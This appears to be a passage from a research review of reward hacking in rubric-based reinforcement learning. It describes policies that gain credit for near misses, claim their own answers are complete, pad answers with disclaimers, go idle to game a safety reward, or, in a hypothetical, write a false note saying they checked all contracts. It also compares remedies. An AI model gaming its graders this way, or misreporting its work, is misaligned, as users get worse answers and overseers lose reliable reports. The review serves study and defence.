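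Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 science questions. In each field, they trained one copy of the model against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another against a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored answers against the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training.

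Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. They then calculated how many of these credits the whole panel rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

| Field and training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate |
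|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 92.1% | Stayed at 15–21% |
| Science, strong judge | 92.1% | Stayed at 19–28% |

The starting rates are high partly because the measure counts only marks that changed from "not met" to "met", and a noisy judge often changes marks by mistake. The rate would also rise if the number of false credits stayed constant while genuine progress ran out.

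The rewards are therefore better evidence of gaming. In the medical run with the weak training judge, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. So the policy did learn to meet more of the criteria at first, but its later gains appeared only in the training judge's scores.

Results on HealthBench, a separate set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, were consistent with this. The same policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge ended at 0.316. Exploitation also rose by about 25 percentage points in larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained against the weak judge in medicine.

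The panel isn't an ideal reference either. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per field. On an F1 measure where 100 is perfect, the panel members scored 79 to 81 and the strong training judge scored 80. The weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Some of the credits that the panel rejected under the strong judge may therefore be reasonable disagreements. (Marking each medical criterion in its own call changed agreement with the experts by less than 1.5 points.)

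The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They have the policy write answers while it can see the rubric, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as training teaches the policy to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four runs, the difference followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and came closest to zero within 100 steps of the score's peak. A developer could therefore use it to decide when to stop training.

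In the same work, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 on medical questions when the model could read the rubric. That was about twice the highest score the policy trained against the weak judge reached without the rubric. Apparently, much of what a model has to learn in training is which criteria to expect, a skill that also helps job candidates when interviewers keep their criteria hidden.

### Three recurring judge errors

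Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described the logical mistake behind each, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into groups. The examples below illustrate the three main groups using the anaemia question.

| Judge's error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for three symptoms with an explanation of each. The answer names three and explains one. |
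| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks why the reader needs a blood test. The answer recommends a test but gives no reason. |
| Matching the topic instead of the claim | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the difference between plasma volume and red cell mass. The answer says that pregnancy affects the blood. |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. This suggests that the policies wrote more text that nearly met the criteria, which the judges accepted, rather than finding a single trick.

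### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether a better judge makes up for what a rubric omits by comparing the original model with the medical policy trained against the strong judge. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they compared the answers without the rubrics.

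The rubric-free judges also rated the answers on a seven-point scale. The table shows how the average ratings changed with training.

| Quality | Medical test questions | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

A likely reason is how the rubrics were weighted. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should include, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing facts that belong in an answer is easier than listing every way it could mislead.

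The trained policy met 42.5% of the criteria for including content, up from 27.6%. It met 49.6% of the criteria for avoiding problems, down slightly from 51.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any answer. These rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

HealthBench's rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding problems, and the decline there was smaller. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the questions also differ. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on rubrics with rebalanced weights.

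The overall rating still fell much less when the judge used in training was stronger. In a comparison of all four runs, the rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training against the weak judge and 0.95 after training against the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31.

### Whether the rubric-free judges are a fair reference

The judges that preferred the original model also used a short, general rubric. Their prompt makes them score completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety before giving an overall rating, much like the Mediating Assessments Protocol. The result therefore compares one rubric with another, and is weak evidence on whether scoring parts separately is a bad idea.

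The prompt also penalizes long answers. Padding lowers the scores for both conciseness and relevance. The factual correctness score depends on the number of false claims, not their proportion, so three errors lower it as much in an answer with fifty claims as in one with ten. Under the instructions, a long list with several mistakes should also score below a short, accurate answer.

The trained policy's errors seem to come largely from saying more. As it met more of the criteria for what to include on a given question, it tended to make more false claims, but the proportion of its claims that were false did not rise. A patient might reasonably care about the number, since any false claim could do harm, while someone else might accept a few more errors for a fuller answer.

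*Rubric Dropout* (2026), which similarly compares a training judge with a stronger judge, argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't widen the gap between their scores. That holds if the bias adds the same amount to every score, but a bias against long answers has a growing effect when training nearly triples their length.

Other evidence supports the rubric-free verdict. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained policies with rubrics for clinical consultations, then showed the answers to two judges from different model families without a rubric. One preferred the untrained model in about two thirds of pairs, and the other in nearly all. A judge from the same family as the training judge found a smaller decline in quality, so developers who check a policy with such a judge may underestimate how much training harmed it.

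The experts in Mahmoud and colleagues' study marked single criteria on answers from other models, and no human rated overall answer quality. There is good evidence that rubric scores and general quality diverged, but the size of the decline in quality depends on how much a reader minds length. Each configuration was also trained only once.

### One claim that satisfies a whole rubric

A policy can earn credit for near misses one criterion at a time, but it can also learn a trick that works on many criteria at once. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found this with science questions in *OPD Before RL*. They first trained a policy to imitate answers from a larger model that had seen the rubrics, then trained it against a rubric judge.

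The policy increasingly described its answers as correct and complete without supplying the content. When asked for a derivation in statistical physics, it produced a response stating that the response had presented the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave it 1.000, the highest possible score.

After 600 training steps, a keyword search flagged such language in 75.2% of the policy's responses. The researchers had the same judge mark the flagged responses again, but told it to give no credit for merely claiming correctness or compliance. The policy's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

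So the extra criteria gave little protection, because on all of them the judge accepted what the response said about itself. The policy may have learned this language from answers that the larger model wrote to satisfy the rubrics. A second policy, trained on the larger model's word-by-word corrections of the policy's own attempts, used such language in only 1.7% of responses. Its score fell only slightly on regrading, from 0.894 to 0.889. But the researchers regraded too few honest answers to show that the stricter instruction is harmless to them.

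### Changing rubrics for long agent tasks

The best evidence for training agents on separate criteria comes from Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*. They trained the model Qwen3.6-27B on AppWorld, a set of nine simulated apps in which an agent writes code to carry out requests. Programs can check whether the agent completed each task, but the researchers used those checks only to measure the results, not in DRACO's training.

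1. The policy attempts a task six times.
2. A judge, GPT-5.4, proposes criteria from the request, then adds more after reading each attempt. It merges them into one list.
3. The judge marks each attempt on each criterion as pass, fail or not applicable, and names the steps responsible.
4. DRACO drops every criterion that no attempt failed, since it can't distinguish the attempts.
5. Each attempt receives a reward of (passes − fails) / (passes + fails). Six passes and two fails give 0.5.

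Ordinary training would then reinforce or discourage every step of an attempt equally. DRACO instead scores each step's quality as the share of the criteria citing it that passed. Suppose an above-average attempt has three equally long steps with quality scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. Ordinary training might give each step one unit of reinforcement, while DRACO gives them 2, 1 and 0 units, which keeps the total the same. In a below-average attempt, the worst steps receive most of the discouragement.

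The table shows results on 168 new tasks, each of which the agent tried three times.

| Source of the training reward | Tasks completed, average | Tasks completed all three times |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 69.4% | 47.6% |
| Programs that check the outcome | 80.0% | 63.3% |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1% | 64.7% |
| Fixed rubric with step credit | 81.9% | 65.5% |
| Changing rubric | 82.1% | 66.3% |
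| Changing rubric with step credit (DRACO) | 85.3% | 72.8% |

Because programs measured these results, the gains can't come from fooling the judge. They mostly reflect greater reliability, since the share of tasks completed at least once in three tries rose by only 3.9 points. Training on random rewards also raised average completion to 74.0%, so some of the improvement doesn't depend on the criteria. The 3.2 points that step credit adds to changing rubrics amount to about five tasks, and Gandhi and colleagues didn't repeat the training to measure how much results vary by chance.

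Within about 25 training steps, the policies passed around 95% of the criteria in the fixed rubrics, so the rubrics could do little to distinguish good attempts from bad ones. This explains why changing the criteria might help, but it isn't evidence of gaming, because an agent can meet nearly every criterion and still fail the task.

The researchers also replaced GPT-5.4 with the policy's own model as judge. On the same attempts, the policy's model passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed and failed 1.3% of those GPT-5.4 had passed. For training, they had this lenient judge mark everything three times and required three passes. The resulting agent completed 81.1% of tasks, so a lenient judge can still provide a useful reward.

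But Gandhi and colleagues did not measure how often the policy earned credit it didn't deserve, or whether this became more common during training. They did not have people check the criteria, and they acknowledge that better results don't prove that credit went to the right steps. The policy could have learned to mislead its judge while completing more tasks.

### Separate safety scores for agents

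The reward in *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) combines separate scores for safe tool use, safe tool inputs, a safe final response and helpfulness to the user. Programs check every criterion except whether the agent refused a request, which a judge model decides. This gives the agent little room to raise its score with persuasive language. The runs are short, at most four turns.

Training Qwen3-8B with RUBAS lowered its average risk score across four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%. Training on a single safe-or-unsafe verdict from another model lowered it only to 26.0%. The RUBAS agent's score on a general test of tool use fell from 83.7% to 79.5%, about the same as with the single verdict.

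Training on the single verdict failed on another model, GLM-4.7-Flash. With all three random seeds, the model produced repetitive text or stopped calling tools. An agent that does nothing is usually safe, so this may be a simple way to game a reward that measures only safety. RUBAS kept the model working and lowered its risk score from 37.1% to 28.2%. However, RUBAS also rewards helpfulness, which the single verdict doesn't measure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate scores.

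Loye and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with one score left out at a time. Without the score for safe responses, the benchmark safety score (100% minus average risk) fell by 12.0 points. Without the score for safe inputs, the benchmark safety score rose by 6.2 points, but tool use got worse by 3.8 points. The scores evidently conflict in places, as incentive theory would predict, so their weights matter.

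The researchers anticipated that a policy might game the scoring by leaving out its reasoning to avoid breaking a safety rule, so they subtract 0.6 from the reward when the reasoning before the final response is empty. They don't report how often the policy tried this or whether it found other shortcuts.

There are few direct observations of agents gaming separate scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that improved an agent by rewriting its instructions, without reinforcement learning. One judge scored the agent's explanations and weighted certain keywords heavily. The system learned to open every explanation with boilerplate full of those words, which raised the score without adding meaning. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the rate of false credit for answers through training, but none of these studies does the same for an agent working on long tasks.

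### Gaming a single overall reward

Models gamed single overall rewards before rubrics became common. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Leo Gao and colleagues, who trained policies against a model that gave each answer one score. Past a certain point, further training lowered the policies' scores from a more reliable model. Agents also exploit tests that return one result. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a comparison of two related DeepSeek models on tasks with exploitable rewards. The one trained with heavy reinforcement learning exploited them 13.9% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the other.

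A judge that gives only a "right" or "wrong" verdict can be just as exploitable. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) first taught a small model to give empty responses, such as a lone bracket, that judges sometimes accept as correct answers to maths problems. In later training, the model came to rely on one of these responses in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems. It did not do so in any run where they had not taught it these responses first.

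Multiplying how often the model already produced a trick by how often the judge accepted it usually predicted which trick would win. If the same holds for rubrics, near misses should spread easily, because ordinary answers already contain many of them.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) separated a judge's bias from the rubric by adding a bonus of 0.5 to the rubric score whenever an answer showed a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to produce the feature while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The bonus applied to the final score, so a policy could have exploited it just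 as well without separate criteria.

This suggests that much of the gaming in rubric training comes from the judge and would also occur with an overall verdict. Adding up weighted scores for separate criteria gives models an extra incentive to include something for every item, and the longer medical answers are consistent with this. But AI judges often favour long answers when they give one overall score too, so the extra length may not be unique to rubrics.

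*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), concludes that training models against checklists consistently produces better results than training them against a single-number reward. This conclusion concerns overall performance, and a reward that produces a better model can still be easier to game.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) contains the nearest comparison of the two kinds of reward for agents. The researchers trained an agent that searches the web and writes reports with citations. Its average benchmark score was 54.7 before this training. When the judge used one general scoring prompt for every question, the average reached 54.8, but three of the four benchmark scores fell. The average reached 55.6 with criteria written for each question, and 56.7 when the model writing the criteria had first searched for relevant information.

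The specific criteria gave the judge more information, so the gain may not come from splitting the score. The benchmarks also use rubrics, which may favour a policy trained on similar ones. Shao and colleagues noticed that an agent could copy sources word for word to make its citations look more accurate. In their full method, a model separate from the judge writes the criteria and can add new ones during training to penalise such behaviour. They also found that a higher reward in training did not always bring better benchmark results.

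None of these researchers ran the experiment needed to find out whether separate criteria make gaming worse. They would need to train two copies of an agent with the same judge, information and number of judge calls, one on an overall verdict and the other on separate criteria. People who had seen neither score would check runs from both copies throughout training.

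## Tests of ways to make separate scores harder to game

Most rubric training adds up weighted marks, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, so a policy that misses the most important requirement can make up the points on others. One remedy changes only the rule for combining marks. Others change the criteria, hide some of them during training, or change how credit is divided between steps.

### The same criteria, combined differently

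*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) tested aggregation rules on clinical questions. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical rubrics with about 30 criteria each, then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the model's score on the rubrics written for each conversation. Appropriateness is its score on general criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored both. It agrees with physicians on the general criteria almost as well as physicians agree with one another (F1 of 0.62 against 0.65).

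Training on a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the message "My baby has a fever," the trained policy wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required the answer not to bury the referral in text.

The researchers then repeated the training with the wording of every criterion unchanged.

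| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with triple weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score from 1 to 10, given after reading the list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and the overall score recovered nearly 40%. Neither reduced coverage. Making answers 42% shorter recovered almost nothing, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. Each figure is an average of three training runs, and both gains also appeared in an 8-billion-parameter model.

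This comes close to a direct test of whether separate criteria make gaming worse, because the weighted sum and the overall score used the same judge, the same list and one judge call per answer. For medical answers, adding up separate marks did more damage than asking for one score. But the policy wrote single answers rather than carrying out agent runs, and an AI model, not people, checked the answers.

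In another test, the researchers kept the weighted sum but added one criterion to every rubric: whether the answer addressed the question, stayed in scope and suited the person asking. Appropriateness rose to 34.2, about as much as it did with grouping. The new criterion covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so this was an easy test to pass. Still, a developer who knows what a rubric omits can recover a good deal by adding it.

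### Why isolated easy items earn less in a group

Let pᵢ be the probability that the policy meets criterion i, wᵢ its weight and W the total weight. Under a weighted sum,

expected reward = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + ... + wₘpₘ) / W

Raising pᵢ from 0 to 1 therefore adds wᵢ / W to the score, whatever else the answer contains. If the weights are equal, a correct decision about emergency care raises the score as much as a reminder to drink water, which the policy can add to almost any answer.

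Now suppose a group k earns its combined weight, Wₖ, only when all its criteria hold. If the policy meets them independently, the group's expected contribution is Wₖ / W times the product of their probabilities. Raising pᵢ from 0 to 1 then adds

(Wₖ / W) × (product of the probabilities of the other criteria in the group)

For example, suppose there are twelve criteria of equal weight in three groups of four. In one group, the policy meets three easy criteria 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. If the criteria are simply summed, meeting any one of them adds 1/12, or 0.083. If a group scores only when all four of its criteria are met, meeting an easy criterion adds an average of 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.027, and meeting the hard one adds 1/3 × 0.9³ = 0.243. The policy then gains nine times as much from meeting the hard criterion as from meeting an easy one. It also gains nine times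 as much from fooling the judge about the hard criterion, which is the weakness of any rule that requires every criterion to hold.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes a way to check these incentives before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points under the sum but subtracted 0.3 under grouping. Deleting the key recommendation subtracted only 0.9 points under the sum and 0.8 under grouping, so grouping didn't help. A harmless paraphrase changed both rewards by about as much as this deletion did. Any developer could run this check on a rubric, since it requires only some judge calls.

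The arithmetic probably isn't the whole explanation. Giving each group partial credit on a four-level scale worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, and the overall score involves no groups. None of these designs awards a fixed amount for a single criterion. The paper therefore doesn't claim that the strict rule is best.

### ProRubric

The paper's full method, ProRubric, also rewrites the criteria. Before training, an AI model sorts each rubric into two to five groups that follow the phases of care, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding what to do next. It turns each group into a short description that ends with a failure clause, a condition that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. These clauses can cover harms that no criterion mentions. For example, recommending a needless high-risk test lowered the score by 5.8 points under ProRubric but did not lower it under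 the sum.

ProRubric reached 36.8 on appropriateness and 35.0 on coverage. This clearly improves on the sum but not on the overall score with the original criteria, and appropriateness is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. When GPT-5.6-luna scored the same answers, ProRubric got 20.3, against 22.4 for plain grouping, 14.4 for the sum and 33.7 for the untrained model. Both judges scored the sum lowest, but their scores do not consistently show that rewriting the criteria helps.

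Part of the remaining loss occurs because ProRubric still adds up the group scores, so a policy can earn more by covering more material. After training with ProRubric, answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 11,700 after training with the sum and 3,000 before training.

Penalizing drift from the original model during training also helped. With a moderate penalty, ProRubric reached 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, while the sum reached 27.9 and 27.7 with the same penalty.

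Ordinary fine-tuning did better still on these medical measures, raising appropriateness to 66.3 with coverage about the same as ProRubric's. The model learned to imitate published answers, each the best of six by rubric score. Picking the best of six answers gives a policy much less opportunity to exploit a rubric than hundreds of updates do, though the quality of the published answers may also explain the result. However, fine-tuning lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of hard science questions by 12 points.

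### Where the effect differed

The researchers repeated the comparison in other domains with four general criteria for appropriateness, such as putting the main request first and including only material that helps. The table shows the change from the untrained model.

| Domain | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
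| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In dialogue, grouping the original criteria or scoring the list as a whole recovered most or all of the loss. In science, these changes recovered at most 3.2 points, and only the rewritten groups did much better. The science rubrics are shorter, with about 7.5 criteria each, and require things like derivations, which a policy can't supply by mentioning a term. In 195 of 300 tests, naming an item left the science reward unchanged. The policy instead added correct but unrequested material. Nobody has explained why writing improved under every reward.

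The weighted sum outscored ProRubric on one science benchmark, 62.9 to 61.1. That benchmark rewards broad coverage, so each extra point has some value of its own.

### An overall score with the criteria in view

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared a summed reward with an overall one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria. In one version, GPT-4o-mini marked each criterion separately, and a formula added the marks, weighting essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7 and optional ones at 0.3. In the other, GPT-4o-mini read the whole list and gave a single score from 1 to 10. The single score produced the best results overall. Gunjal and colleagues say that fixed sums give more control but can be brittle.

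Training still worked better when the judge could read the criteria. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, a policy trained on the judge's overall score reached 35.9% when the judge saw the criteria and 23.9% when it didn't. When the judge saw a reference answer instead, the policy reached 31.7%. Here too, much of the rubric's value may come from guiding what the judge looks for.

These results don't show whether the single score was harder to game, because GPT-4o-mini also evaluated the trained policies. A policy that had learned to fool it would have looked better.

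### Hiding part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* keeps the weighted sum but leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step. It scores all the answers to one question on the same shortened list so that the comparison between them is fair. The judge still marks every criterion in one call, so the method needs no extra judging.

Hiding some criteria during training is meant to make shortcuts less dependable. For example, a policy might learn to open every answer with a bulleted summary because this satisfies a criterion like "well-organized." If that criterion is hidden half the time, the summary often adds nothing to the score.

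A small calculation shows why this might favour broad improvement. Suppose two answers are both 3 points above average. One gains all 3 points on a single criterion, and the other gains 1 point on each of three criteria. If training hides each criterion half the time, both answers have an average lead of 1.5 points. But the first answer's lead is either 3 or 0, with a variance of 2.25, while the second answer's lead has a variance of 0.75. Learning should be slower with the noisier signal. The paper offers this as an intuition, not a proof.

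The researchers trained models with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, scored the models' answers to new questions. The table shows averages for an 8-billion-parameter model late in training. False credit is the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the stronger judge rejected.

| Share of criteria hidden | Medicine: stronger judge's score | Medicine: false credit | Science: stronger judge's score | Science: false credit |
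|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.4% | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.9% | 56.8 | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 37.2% | 57.4 | 29.5% |

False credit fell but remained common. Hiding 60% of the criteria lowered the medical score to 27.7, apparently because the remaining criteria covered too little. Another method gives more weight to the criteria that best distinguish a policy's attempts. It scored 27.0, which was worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

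Rubrics often state one requirement several times, which makes hiding criteria at random during training less effective. If three criteria state the same requirement and training hides each independently half the time, the requirement is fully hidden only one time in eight. Hiding similar criteria as a block raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

The medical gains may be partly luck, because the researchers ran nearly every setting only once. They repeated one setting, a 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the criteria hidden, and it scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in another. With the full rubric, the model scored 23.2. The science gains at 8 billion parameters are larger and more convincing.

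Hiding criteria mainly slowed the decline after the policy had peaked. With the full rubric, the 8-billion-parameter model's best scores were 31.2 in medicine and 67.5 in science, both higher than the averages late in training with half the criteria hidden. So a developer who can tell when to stop training may gain more from stopping than from hiding criteria. Knowing when to stop requires a signal other than the reward, such as occasional checks by a stronger judge. In this experiment, the stronger judge cost at least 20 times as much to use as the training judge.

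### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for loopholes before a policy can find them. Their system, RubricArmor, works in rounds.

1. An attacker model reads the question and the rubric. It writes an answer that should meet every criterion while failing the task, and describes the defect.
2. A judge marks the answer against the rubric. If it gets full marks, another judge, which can't see the rubric, decides whether the defect is real and serious.
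3. A repair model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the other valid requirements are intact.
4. The rounds end after seven, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

For example, a rubric might check only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the repair adds a check for that error.

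On pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, the repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing an answer. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the gain came from better criteria.

They also trained three small models on 2,000 user questions. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though the size of the gain varied. On a test that adjusts for answer length, Qwen2.5-3B's win rate against a reference model was 18.2% with the original rubrics and 24.3% with the repaired ones, while Qwen3-4B's was 41.7% with the originals and 42.4% with the repaired ones.

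Yang and colleagues call this indirect evidence about gaming, and they didn't track false credit during training. An attacker may also miss loopholes that a policy finds in training. The method needs many model calls for each question, but only once, before training. Mistakes by the judge of defects can end up in the rubric.

### Revising criteria as the policy changes

Even a good list of criteria fails if the judge gives credit for content that isn't there. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit on a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything the criterion required, leaving general statements in place. As judges, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. In one case, the criterion required the model to ask where a patient lived, and the judge gave credit for a statement that guidelines differ between regions.

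MetaRubric has the judge give three scores from 0 to 1 for each criterion: whether the answer meets the requirement, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest score becomes the credit. If the judge gives the answer about regions 0.9 for meeting the requirement but 0 for containing the question, the answer earns 0. To test whether the facts are in the policy's answer, a small model also tries to answer multiple-choice questions using only that answer.

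The system periodically pauses to update the rubric. It puts more weight on the kinds of criteria that the policy often fails, within limits that preserve their order of importance. It may also reword one criterion, such as changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location." It keeps the new wording only if this brings judgements of held-out answers closer to those of a reference panel and a separate review finds the requirement unchanged. Without these checks, the criteria could drift towards whatever the policy already does.

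On medical questions with known yes, no or maybe answers, Qwen3-4B scored 78.4% after MetaRubric training and 72.4% after ordinary rubric training. The correct answers were fixed, so the model can't have gained by fooling a judge. But a variant of the standard training algorithm, with none of MetaRubric's changes, reached 76.6%. This variant also scored slightly higher than MetaRubric on a hard part of HealthBench, 13.3 to 13.0.

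Fan and Yoon removed parts of MetaRubric to see which mattered. On the hard HealthBench questions, dropping the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points, and freezing both the wording and the weights lowered it by 3.2. Training a new policy on the final version of the rubric gave 9.0, below the 10.6 from ordinary training. The benefit apparently comes from changing the criteria alongside the policy, not from the final list itself. However, they ran each setting only once, and their main results measure accuracy, not false credit. MetaRubric is also the most elaborate of these remedies, with separate model calls for judging, proposing changes and reviewing those changes.

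### Crediting the worst step

Adding up a judge's scores for every step of a long solution can reward a policy for steps that look good but make no progress. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found this in mathematics in *Stop Summation*. They trained a model on human labels to score each step, then used its scores as a training reward.

Standard reinforcement learning credits a step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. PURE, Cheng and colleagues' method, credits each step up to the worst one with the worst step's score and gives the steps after it no credit. Here is a simplified example with invented scores.

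| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| 2. Plans an approach | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| 3. Makes an algebra mistake | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| 4. Continues neatly from the wrong line | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Summing the step scores strongly reinforces restating the problem and planning, even when the solution is wrong. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, models trained this way learned to write only the thinking steps and never solve the problem. A policy can also increase the sum by adding steps with positive scores. Padding doesn't raise the reward if the lowest step score is used instead, because extra steps can't increase the minimum.

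Training with the sum collapsed almost immediately. PURE performed about as well as training on checks of the final answer, in about 30% as many training steps. The best model, which was also trained with final-answer checks on a tenth of the problems, averaged 53.3% across five mathematics benchmarks.

Models trained with PURE still gamed their scores. PURE bases the reward on the worst step, so each extra step is another chance of a low score, and training can favor writing fewer steps. The researchers saw models reduce their solutions to a single step or to none. To prevent single-step solutions, they changed how the method compares attempts. Training could also collapse within five updates when the answer checker accepted long, repetitive solutions as correct.

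The rule would need changing for agents because they often repair their own mistakes. An agent that opens the wrong file, notices and then opens the right one would still get the score for its worst step. GUIDE had a similar problem when it required every segment to succeed.

### Rewarding each step by an overseer's foresight

An agent can also spread a trick over several steps. Suppose the office agent writes a note at step 12 saying it has checked all 24 contracts, and at the end the judge reads the note and accepts the run. Ordinary training would reinforce writing the note, because it credits every earlier step for the final score.

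*MONA* (2025) blocks that flow. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Its training rule gives step t no credit for what later steps earn:

ordinary credit = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + ...

MONA credit = rₜ + aₜ

Here r is a step's immediate reward, and aₜ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the agent's prospects, made without waiting for the outcome. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, because an overseer who understands why a step is useful will approve it. But training gives it no incentive to learn a plan that the overseer can't understand, because later rewards aren't credited to earlier steps.

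In the office example, the false note would earn credit only if the overseer approved it at step 12, when checking the record would show that the agent had listed 22 files. *MONA* describes a tradeoff in which the agent can still fool the overseer about a single step, but that kind of gaming is easier to deal with than a scheme spread over many steps.

MONA limits the agent's foresight to the overseer's. Unlike ordinary training, it can't discover the value of a step that looks pointless but turns out to be essential. Judging every step of a 150-step run would also take far more calls than judging the result.

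### Applying the remedies to long agent runs

No published study has tested any of the rubric remedies on long agent runs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, *Rubric Dropout*, RubricArmor and MetaRubric trained policies to write answers, and PURE trained them to solve mathematics problems. The closest evidence from agents is DRACO's gain from changing the criteria during training, but DRACO didn't measure false credit, so the gain doesn't show that the changes reduced gaming.

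Some remedies would be easier to transfer to agents than others. A developer could group an agent's criteria or hide some of them without changing anything else in the training setup. A RubricArmor-style attacker would have more difficulty, because it would have to act in a working environment and produce a whole run that meets every criterion but still fails the user, rather than just write a bad answer.

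## Separate scores in audits and reviews of working agents

Developers already use separate scores to decide whether to accept an agent's code, whether to release a model and how serious an incident was. Reviewers seldom score the same runs by two comparable methods, so their reviews provide little evidence on which method is more accurate. The reviews do show which problems a list of checks misses in real work.

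### Code that passes every test

Automated software tests are a strict form of decomposed evaluation. Each test checks one behaviour, and a code change must pass them all. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has twice compared such tests with human review. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tests came from the people who originally did the work, and the agent couldn't see them.

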